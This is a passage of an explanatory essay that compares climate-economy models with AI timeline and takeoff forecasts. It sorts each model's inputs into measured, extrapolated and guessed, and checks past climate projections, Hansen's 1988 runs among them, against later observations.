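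The discount rate is different because more data could not settle a disagreement about how much future people count. Stern and Nordhaus both gave reasons for their figures, so the figures aren't completely arbitrary. The working group used a middle rate of 3% without claiming that it was correct. A government can do better by choosing its rate openly and publishing the results for several others, which also shows how much the price depends on the rate.

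Pindyck thinks governments could justify cutting emissions without waiting for better models. He compares the cuts to buying insurance against a catastrophe, and he proposes that economists and climate scientists agree on plausible probabilities and sizes for the worst outcomes, much as analysts once did for nuclear war. If the benefit of avoiding those outcomes stayed large across reasonable discount rates, it would justify strict limits on emissions without a detailed damage function.

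## Find the assumptions that set the date in an AI timeline model

Pindyck distrusted the damage function because modellers had made up the numbers that determined the result. A policymaker can check an AI timeline model for the same weakness by asking whether each input was measured, extrapolated from a past trend or guessed. At their core, most timeline models project how much effective compute developers will have each year and estimate how much a milestone requires. The forecast date is the year in which the projected compute reaches the requirement.

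### Biological Anchors

Cotra calculated the supply by multiplication:

*effective compute = spending on the largest training run × computation per dollar × gain from better algorithms*

The requirement is much harder to estimate, because nobody has built transformative AI. Cotra started from the human brain, but the computation it took to produce one can be counted in different ways. She used six, which she called anchors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has summarised them.

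The lifetime anchor counts the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra raised her first estimate for this anchor tenfold, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, and assumes that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes that the AI computes as fast as a brain but has only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

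The other three anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, assume a neural network of ordinary design that computes as fast as a brain. They differ in how long the AI has to work before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it. A few seconds might be enough for a true-or-false question, while a research project could take months. The short-horizon anchor allows up to 17 minutes, the medium one up to 12 days and the long one up to 32 years. Cotra considered the length of this horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the model.

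We can turn a requirement into a date by starting from the 10²³ calculations that GPT-3 took in 2020. The medium anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, which is 11.5 powers of ten more. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, effective compute gains 2.8 powers of ten by 2025. Cotra expected slower growth after that, with spending doubling every two years, the price of computation halving every two and a half, and algorithms doubling in efficiency every two to three. Together these multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, which adds another 6.7 powers of ten by 2042. If the largest training run cost a billion dollars in 2025, as she expected, spending reaches her ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP around 2042. Growth then drops to about 1.8 times a year, and the last 2 powers of ten take until 2050.

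If effective compute keeps growing at the 10.7 times a year reported in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the same gap closes in 2031. Here is the same sum for all six anchors:

| Anchor | Calculations required | Weight | Year affordable at Cotra's growth rates | Year affordable at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2031 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2041 | 2029 |
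| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2044 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2050 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2060 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2076 | 2038 |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low. Her own calculation was more careful than this one because it used a range of values around each anchor and limited how far algorithms could improve. It gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

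Changing the growth rate moves the medium anchor's date by 19 years. It also makes the choice of anchor matter less, because the dates in the last column span 13 years instead of 45. But those dates assume growth that hasn't happened yet. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year through 2025 and 2.5 a year after that, the medium anchor becomes affordable in about 2041, even without a ceiling on spending.

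Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a measurement. Hernandez and Brown had reported in 2020 that the best image-recognition system of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 system to reach the same accuracy, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two or three years because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities of transformative AI. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 system was an easy one. Her data therefore came from a different kind of task, and her adjustment moved the estimate further from what happened.

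### Extending METR's trend

METR works out a time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how an AI system's chance of success falls as software tasks get longer. To forecast a date from it, we need a present horizon, a doubling time and a target:

*months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)*

Suppose the best AI system in May 2026 has an 80% horizon of 3 hours, and the milestone requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year. The horizon has to grow 667-fold, which is 9.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI reaches the milestone after 38 months, in the summer of 2029. If each takes seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025, AI reaches it after 66 months, in late 2031.

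The time horizon that AI must reach to qualify as an Automated Coder is a guess. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years.

| Horizon the milestone needs | Doublings from 3 hours | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 months | 41 months |
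| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months |
| 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | 64 months | 112 months |

These waits end between spring 2028 and autumn 2035. Kokotajlo and colleagues changed both inputs in April 2026. Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That shortens the wait by about six months at a four-month doubling time. He also cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens the wait by 14 months over 9.4 doublings. The change in doubling time was based on data, including METR's revised measurements and results for new AI systems.

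Even measured time horizons need care. Kokotajlo notes that the people METR timed on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and that the curve-fitting can lower an AI system's horizon when it improves on some tasks. He guesses that neither problem matters much. The kind of task matters more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) forecasts a 50% horizon of years to decades at the end of 2026 on tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. The 90% horizon on such tasks would be more like hours or days. An AI system's time horizon therefore depends on the kind of task and the success rate chosen.

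The AI Futures Project also uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. METR's trend goes back to 2019, so the rule supports extending it into the early 2030s but not to 2050. The team warns that its simulations, which run into the 2050s and beyond, become less reliable the further ahead they go.

### What the horizon does in the AI Futures Model

A simple extension of METR's trend would make the horizon depend only on the date. The AI Futures Model instead expresses the trend in terms of effective compute, because horizons may have grown quickly as a result of companies buying more chips and hiring more researchers, and companies may not be able to keep doing so at the same pace.

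Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year while the horizon doubles every four months. Each tenfold increase then brings three doublings, and the 9.4 doublings in the example require about 1,300 times today's effective compute. The model projects when a leading company will have that much. This takes just over three years at tenfold growth a year, as before, or four and a half if growth slows to fivefold. The projection includes the company's computing power, its staff and AI's help with research, which matters much more after the Automated Coder arrives.

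The modellers also assume that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. They argue that AI will eventually beat people at software tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. If it only doubled at a steady pace, it would always be finite, and companies should still hire people for longer tasks.

A small change in this assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take:

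*d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)*

With *d* = 4 and *n* = 9.4, a steady pace (*r* = 1) gives 38 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (*r* = 0.9), the total falls to 25 months, and if each takes 10% more (*r* = 1.1), it rises to 58. At *r* = 0.9 the target hardly matters, because reaching a 100-year horizon takes 33 months and reaching an infinite one takes 40. The AI Futures Model uses effective compute instead of months, but the same arithmetic applies.

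In December 2025, Kokotajlo's settings gave an Automated Coder in 2029. They gave 2034 with a steady exponential and everything else unchanged, and 2030 with a steady exponential and a four-month doubling time.

The argument for infinity seems reasonable to me, but it gives no date for the bend. The team accepts that the horizon could follow a steady exponential for years and then jump. Recent data don't settle the date either. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, which might be the start of the bend, but Kokotajlo leaned towards a different explanation, that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, a training method, and would soon be unable to expand it so quickly. Other benchmarks, which nobody expects to go to infinity, sped up at the same time. He also worried that METR would have to give up measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are expensive to build and time.

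Thomas Kwa of METR has built a model that avoids the problem. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and finds that one of them, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has 8 parameters and doesn't use a time horizon. It starts from the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, which he puts at 25 to 50% in January 2026, and raises that share along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

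But Kwa also has to assume how steep the curve is, and he supposes that going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. By his formula, going from 50% to 99% then takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times more. At his starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years, not counting any help from AI or any slowdown in growth. He describes the assumptions behind his parameters as "basically educated guesses", partly borrowed from other timeline models, and says he wrote the whole thing in about 15 hours. His median for 99% automation is 2032. He made several deliberately cautious assumptions, and he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

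### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project also wanted an alternative to the time horizon. Lifland and colleagues added two, and the one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

*months needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))*

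Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 now, that the amount above 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The required uplift is still a guess, but a wrong guess changes the date less than it does with time horizons. Using the full model's median of 32 instead of 20 would add less than four months. Today's uplift affects the date more. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

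The doubling time is even harder to establish. In surveys of Anthropic staff, the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because the AI system in the later survey was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers' impressions.

The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. A small error in the earlier figure would also change the result a lot, because the calculation uses only the amount above 1. If the true earlier uplift was 1.1 instead of 1.25, the amount above 1 grew thirtyfold in those seven months, not twelvefold.

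The other new method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The index was at 161 in August 2026 and rising by about 15 points a year. The modellers extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company will have when it first builds an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. They also expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

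A simpler calculation from December 2025 shows how much the date depends on the revenue threshold. AI companies then earned about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace they would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. A threshold of $1 trillion would move the date to autumn 2028.

For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence, since each method has its own data. But one person chose all the guessed inputs, and the team admits that it may have unknowingly favoured its existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift sum before he chose his own uplift figures. A climate modeller who looked at the temperature record before choosing a cloud parameter would face the same doubt.

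### Sorting the inputs

This table sorts the main inputs of each method:

| Method | Measured | Extrapolated | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | Computation used to train GPT-3; past spending and prices; efficiency gains in image recognition | Growth in spending, computation per dollar and algorithms | The anchors and their weights; the ceiling on spending |
| Time horizon | Horizons on METR's tasks; the doubling time so far | The doubling time from now on; growth in computing power and staff | The horizon an Automated Coder needs; how much easier each doubling gets |
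| Kwa's simpler model | Recent growth in computing power | Growth in computing power, staff and software efficiency | The share of tasks AI can do now; how quickly that share rises; how fast software progress gets harder |
| Coding uplift | A study and staff surveys, which disagree | The doubling time of uplift above 1 | Today's uplift, within the range of the evidence; the uplift an Automated Coder needs |
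| Revenue | Company revenue; benchmark scores | The link between scores and revenue | The revenue at which an Automated Coder arrives |

Every method except Kwa's needs a guess about where the milestone lies on its scale, and Kwa's needs a guess about how quickly AI approaches the milestone. No data can supply these numbers yet, because nobody has seen an Automated Coder. A climate projection doesn't need such a guess, because a ministry that wants to know when warming will pass 2 °C chooses the threshold itself, and the model only has to calculate the warming.

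The published dates also include adjustments made outside the models. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. In August 2026, Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60%. Such adjustments are sensible, but an official should ask for the forecast before and after them.

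The three forecasters ended up with these dates for the Automated Coder in August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same model. Their medians are about two years apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. An agency would get a similar answer from any of them about how soon it might need safeguards, but not about how long it can safely wait.

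The AI Futures Project also clarified in August that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its documentation had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. A government considering a slowdown needs to know whether a date already allows for one, because adding the effect of its policy to such a date would count that effect twice.

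Before relying on a date, an official can ask the modellers to rerun the model with low, middle and high values for each guessed input. The AI Futures Project's website lets anyone do this for its model. If the date stays within the period that matters for the decision, the guesses matter little. If one guess moves the date by twenty years, as in Kwa's test, the official should plan for the whole range.

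## Find the assumptions that set the speed in a takeoff model

A takeoff model starts roughly where a timeline model stops. The faster the takeoff, the less time a government has to respond to the first clear warnings. The speed depends mainly on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Most takeoff models describe these two rates with an equation from growth economics.

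### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced a version of the equation in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. For AI software it looks like this:

*growth rate of software = constant × effort^p ÷ software^β*

The exponent *p* is below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and have to share the same computers, so doubling their number doesn't double their speed. The exponent β is above 0 because people find the easy improvements first. With typical values of *p* = 0.3 and β = 0.25, doubling the research effort speeds progress up by 23%, while each doubling of software slows it by 16%. A team of constant size therefore takes longer to achieve each doubling than the one before.

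Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company's computing power stays fixed. Modellers count software as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Each doubling of software therefore doubles the research effort too. The pace rises by a factor of 1.23 and falls by a factor of 1.19, a net gain of about 3.5%. In general:

*next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − p)*

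The returns parameter *r* is *p* ÷ β, here 1.2. It is unrelated to the ratio *r* in the time-horizon formula. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last, so research speeds itself up without any new chips. If *r* is exactly 1, software grows exponentially at a steady rate, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows. Researchers can estimate *r* from history, because it is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

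### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used the growth equation for both software and chips, but started before AI could do all the research. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. A task counted as automatable only if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority, and if there were enough chips to run the AI at the necessary scale.

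Davidson first estimated how much more effective compute it takes to train AI for all the tasks than for a fifth of them. His best guess for this gap was 10,000 times more, or four powers of ten, but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. If effective compute grows by half a power of ten a year, crossing a gap of four powers takes eight years. A gap of one would take two years, and eight would take sixteen. He said evidence from machine learning and biology only weakly informed his guess.

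Davidson then replaced the steady growth with a simulation. In it, crossing the gap took about 12 years when only people did the research, and 5 years when AI took over tasks as it improved. He also ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The median was about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone rerun the simulation with other inputs.

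The speed also depends on how far progress on one task can make up for slow work on another. Suppose a research team spends half its time coding and half deciding which experiments to run. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the team finishes nearly twice as many projects. Even infinitely fast coding would only double output. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in this example. With an elasticity of 1, a 100-fold increase in coding would raise output tenfold, and further increases could raise it without limit.

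In Davidson's model, tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest, and so does a shortage of physical equipment. His *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if equipment and technology stayed the same. He therefore distinguished the takeoff of AI's abilities from the takeoff of its effects. A government that waits for GDP growth to jump may learn that AI's abilities have taken off long after it happened.

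### The economy's side of the loop

Epoch AI describes its *GATE* model (2025) as an integrated assessment model, like DICE. One part turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third turns automated tasks into output, some of which pays for more investment.

Its growth equations for chips and software use research spending instead of the number of researchers, and they include ceilings. Once software has completed half the doublings needed to reach its ceiling, the same spending at the same level of difficulty produces half the growth. Building chips faster costs disproportionately more, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. A heat limit also caps computing at what 1% of the solar energy reaching the Earth could power.

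*GATE* borrows Davidson's gap to decide how many tasks AI can do. With a gap of four powers of ten, automation stays at today's level until effective compute is within a factor of 10,000 of what full automation requires. After that, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that remained at the start. Epoch AI chose this straight-line rule because it is simple, and lets users replace it. Like the damage function in a climate-economy model, the rule links a measurable quantity to an economic result that nobody has yet observed.

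The model also assumes a single planner who invests to maximise people's consumption over time and who, by default, foresees the future perfectly. Real AI companies compete and make mistakes, so *GATE* is better suited to studying how ceilings or building costs would change the path than to forecasting how fast companies will move. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor *GATE*'s developers claim that their models describe well what happens after AI has fully automated AI research.

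### A feedback loop without new chips

Davidson and Houlden (2025) model the period after full automation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and whose computing power then stops growing. Their results depend on how much faster software progress becomes when the AI systems replace the researchers, how large *r* is, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

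The growth equation gives one answer to the first question. Thirty times as many researchers make progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times faster. Researchers who think 30 times faster make it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times faster, a larger gain because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together, the two changes make progress 15 times faster. In interviews, five AI researchers gave answers that implied a factor of 10 when they were asked directly and 28 when they were asked about each source of speed separately. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy improvements.

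They started their estimate of *r* from Epoch AI's finding that computer-vision software doubled in efficiency 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then adjusted it five times:

| Adjustment | Value of *r* after it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency gains in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve AI after its main training as well | 4 |
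| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments are much larger than the final estimate's distance from 1, so the data don't establish that research would speed itself up. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%.

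For the first few doublings, however, the initial jump matters more than *r* does. Software has recently doubled about every three months by their measure, so ten doublings would take 30 months at today's pace. Here is how long they would take after full automation, with *p* at 0.3 and *r* held constant:

| Initial speed-up | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 89 months | 13 months | 8 months |
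| 8 times | 22 months | 3.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 32 times | 5.5 months | 3.5 weeks | 2.3 weeks |

If *r* stayed at 1.2 and the initial speed-up were 8, software would become infinitely good after 11 months. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by lowering *r* a little with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 powers of ten above the first fully automated system, based on a list of ways AI could learn more efficiently than a human brain. They call this estimate a massive remaining uncertainty.

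They estimate about a 60% chance that the first year brings more than three years of AI progress at recent rates, and about a 20% chance that it brings more than ten. Half of recent progress came from more computing power, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a critic objected that 40 pages of growth theory and simulation made crude estimates look more solid than they were. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. The criticism still matters for policy, because an official may see the 60% without the warning.

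### From automated coding to self-improvement

The AI Futures Model divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until a company has an Automated Coder. In the second, AI improves at research taste, meaning judgement about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence or its progress stalls.

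Faster coding matters less as the takeoff proceeds, because the company can write experiments faster than its chips can run them. Better research taste still helps, since a good researcher learns more from each experiment. The fastest takeoffs in the model therefore usually depend on taste improving fast enough to speed up research by itself.

The AI Futures Project summarises this with a parameter *b*, the ratio of the time each doubling of research uplift takes to the time the previous one took. If *b* is 0.7, each doubling takes 70% as long as the last. The formula for adding up time-horizon doublings also works here, with *b* as the ratio.

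Research uplift and software don't double at the same rate, because doubling the research effort less than doubles the pace. The two parameters are related by *b* = 2^(1/r − 1), so an *r* above 1 means a *b* below 1. The model behind *AI 2027* used values of *r* between 1.56 and 2.77, which put *b* at roughly 0.7. In the December 2025 model the median was 1.2. The table also converts Davidson and Houlden's median, and it assumes for illustration that the first doubling takes three months:

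| Source of *b* | *b* | Ten doublings, relative to the first | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* model | 0.7 | 3.2 times | 10 months |
| Davidson and Houlden's median *r* | 0.89 | 6.3 times | 19 months |
| Steady doublings | 1 | 10 times | 30 months |
| December 2025 model, median | 1.2 | 26 times | 6.5 years |

Ten doublings multiply uplift by about 1,000, so in this example the older model's median takeoff is over within a year, while the newer model's has barely started. But *b* varies widely across the newer model's runs. It was below 1 in 38% of them and at least as aggressive as in the older model in 17%.

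The table makes the newer model look slower than it is, because *b* leaves out new chips and better coding, which the full model includes. With Lifland's settings, the full model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of an Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will also speed up chip design and production.

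In the model, early dates tend to go with fast takeoffs. Among the runs that reached the older milestone of a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a lower *b* than the *AI 2027* model's median. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early dates and fast takeoffs go together. If AI takes longer to automate research, companies will have built up far more computing power by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. A government therefore cannot assume that a late date would mean a slow takeoff.

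### Whether experiments run short of computing power

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1 between researchers' labour and computing power. The assumption is crucial because AI would multiply the labour while the chips stayed the same. Suppose both inputs have equal weight and labour grows 900-fold, as it would if 30 AI systems thinking 30 times as fast replaced each person. The combined research input would rise 30-fold with an elasticity of 1, but at most double with an elasticity of 0.5. In the second case, adding more AI researchers would achieve almost nothing, and the loop would stall even if past data had given an *r* well above 1.

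In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) accept that experiments take a lot of computing power and that training a new system takes months, but they think AI could work around both limits. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so Eth and Davidson expect that AI could keep making both faster. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* also guessed that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow them down by only 40%.

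Davidson and Houlden used a variant of their model to test the effect of training time. If a company has to halve its training time whenever progress doubles in speed, it has to use some of its software gains to shorten training. In a typical accelerating run, software then has to double six times, rather than five, for progress to double in speed. The chance of making three years of progress in one year hardly changed. Retraining therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than the supply of chips for experiments.

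The economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that the loop could last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, while Davidson and Houlden expect several tenfold improvements. Historical data can't easily settle this, because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. Davidson and Houlden lowered *r* from 4 to 3 to allow for the chips, an adjustment based on judgement rather than measurement. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts disagree mainly because the evidence is weak and earlier studies used flawed data and models. A better test would give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

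### Whether anyone can measure research taste

The AI Futures Project chose research taste because it expects taste to drive any software-only takeoff. To work out *b*, it needs to know how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The rate at which AI's taste improves accounts for most of the difference from *AI 2027*. The team had no direct record of AI's research taste, so it used historical data on how quickly AI moved from the bottom to the top of the human range on other measures.

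That is a reasonable substitute if judgement about experiments improves as those other abilities do. It could be too optimistic if judgement depends on slow feedback from long projects, where an AI system gets few chances to learn. Kokotajlo checked his settings at the point where AI makes coders about ten times faster. The model gave AI the taste of a median researcher at an AI company by then, and he thought that sounded about right. This shows that the model matches his intuition, which isn't an independent measurement.

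Davidson and Houlden avoid estimating taste separately by converting every improvement into an equivalent number of extra AI copies, but they then have to decide how many copies a more capable system is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that each doubling of training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of software, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. If they had kept their other adjustments in proportion, *r* would have been 1.0 with the lower estimate and 1.5 with the higher one. Research would therefore keep a steady pace under the lower estimate and accelerate under the higher one.

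Measurements of how much AI already speeds up research can narrow the range of starting points, but they cannot show directly how later doublings will behave. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speeds to arrive within a year, and he thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than particular parameter values. High and low values of *b* therefore cover only part of the uncertainty, and an official should also ask for a run in which extra AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

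## Check climate projections against later observations

To find out whether a model's result is right, somebody has to wait and compare it with what happened, because rerunning the model with other inputs can't show this. Climate modellers began publishing projections of future temperature around 1970, so others have had time to check them.

### Seventeen projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues made the fullest comparison in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They looked for papers that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels used to project them, and found 14 projections published between 1970 and 1993. They added one from each of the IPCC's first three reports, then compared each of the 17 with observations from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection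 out of the main count because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

The first test compares projected and observed temperature trends over time. A projection passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the trends includes zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

A projection can fail this test only because the modeller guessed future emissions wrongly. Eight of the 17 projections assumed a forcing that grew clearly faster or more slowly than the real one. Suppose the household with the gas spreadsheet forecasts its gas use for a winter of 2,400 degree-days, and the winter has only 2,000. The forecast is 2,000 kilowatt-hours too high, although the figure of 5 kilowatt-hours per degree-day may be exactly right. The household can check that figure by dividing the gas it burned for heating by the actual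 number of degree-days.

The second test does the same with warming and forcing:

*implied response = 3.7 × warming ÷ increase in forcing*

The implied response is the warming per unit of forcing, multiplied by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. It estimates the warming when carbon dioxide has gradually doubled but the deep ocean hasn't caught up, so it is lower than the climate sensitivity. If forcing grows by 0.4 watts per square metre a decade and temperature by 0.18 °C, the implied response is about 1.7 °C. A modeller who assumed twice the growth in forcing but used the same physics would project twice the warming, but the implied response would be the same. Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this test.

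Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which in simplified form is:

*skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of forecasting no change)*

A perfect projection scores 1, and a projection worse than a forecast of no change scores below 0. Forecasting no change was plausible in the 1970s, when people thought the world had been cooling for decades, but by 1990 that forecast was easier to beat.

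The average skill was 0.69 on both tests, even though more projections passed the second. Several later projections scored higher on the second test, and some early ones scored lower. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing. He counted only carbon dioxide, which made his forcing too low, and ignored the ocean's delaying effect on warming, which made his response too strong. These errors cancelled in his temperature projection. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection failed both tests because their calculation left out some of the physics of the stratosphere and water vapour. Schneider identified the problem in 1975, and his corrected 1981 projection passed the second test.

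Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers, argues in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the results should increase confidence in current models, because simple and complex models both did well. I would give more weight to the simple models' results. Only four of the 17 projections came from general circulation models (GCMs), and three of those were runs of the same model. The record is therefore stronger evidence for how models treat the energy balance than for their detailed simulation of winds, clouds and rain.

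### Hansen's 1988 projection

Those three runs are the best-known climate projection of all. In 1988 James Hansen of NASA told the US Congress about results from a GCM with very coarse boxes, 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude (Hansen, Fung and colleagues (1988), *Global Climate Changes as Forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies Three-Dimensional Model*). He had run it for three scenarios and called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible. Hausfather and colleagues scored them as follows:

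| Scenario | Assumed forcing, compared with what happened | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high emissions | Grew 97% faster | 0.38 (failed) | 0.81 (passed) |
| B: middle path | Grew 27% faster | 0.48 (failed) | 0.79 (passed) |
| C: drastic cuts | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 (failed) | 0.28 (failed) |

Hansen's Scenario B projected warming about 54% faster than observed between 1988 and 2017. Its forcing also grew 27% faster, mainly because Hansen had expected more methane and halocarbons, which include CFCs. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. That is within the uncertainty of the observations, so the projection passes. But the emissions assumptions explain only part of the excess warming, and the model was probably also a little too sensitive.

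Scenario C has the highest skill on temperature although its assumptions were furthest from what people did, so an official who judged the three scenarios only by their temperature curves would have picked the wrong one. The second test doesn't work for Scenario C either, because it needs forcing that grows fairly steadily. Scenario C's forcing stopped growing while the planet was still warming in response to earlier increases, so the test would mean dividing that warming by almost no new forcing.

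The score also depends on the period. In RealClimate's updated comparison, the observed trend from 1984 to 2025 was 0.23 °C per decade, while Scenario B projected 0.29, about 26% too high.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. commented under Schmidt's article that Hansen's forecasts simply "ran hot". That matters more to some users than to others. A ministry that sets emission targets chooses its own inputs, so it mainly needs the ratio of warming to forcing to be right. A port authority deciding how high to build also relies on the emissions guess, and for that purpose Scenario B's warming was 54% too high.

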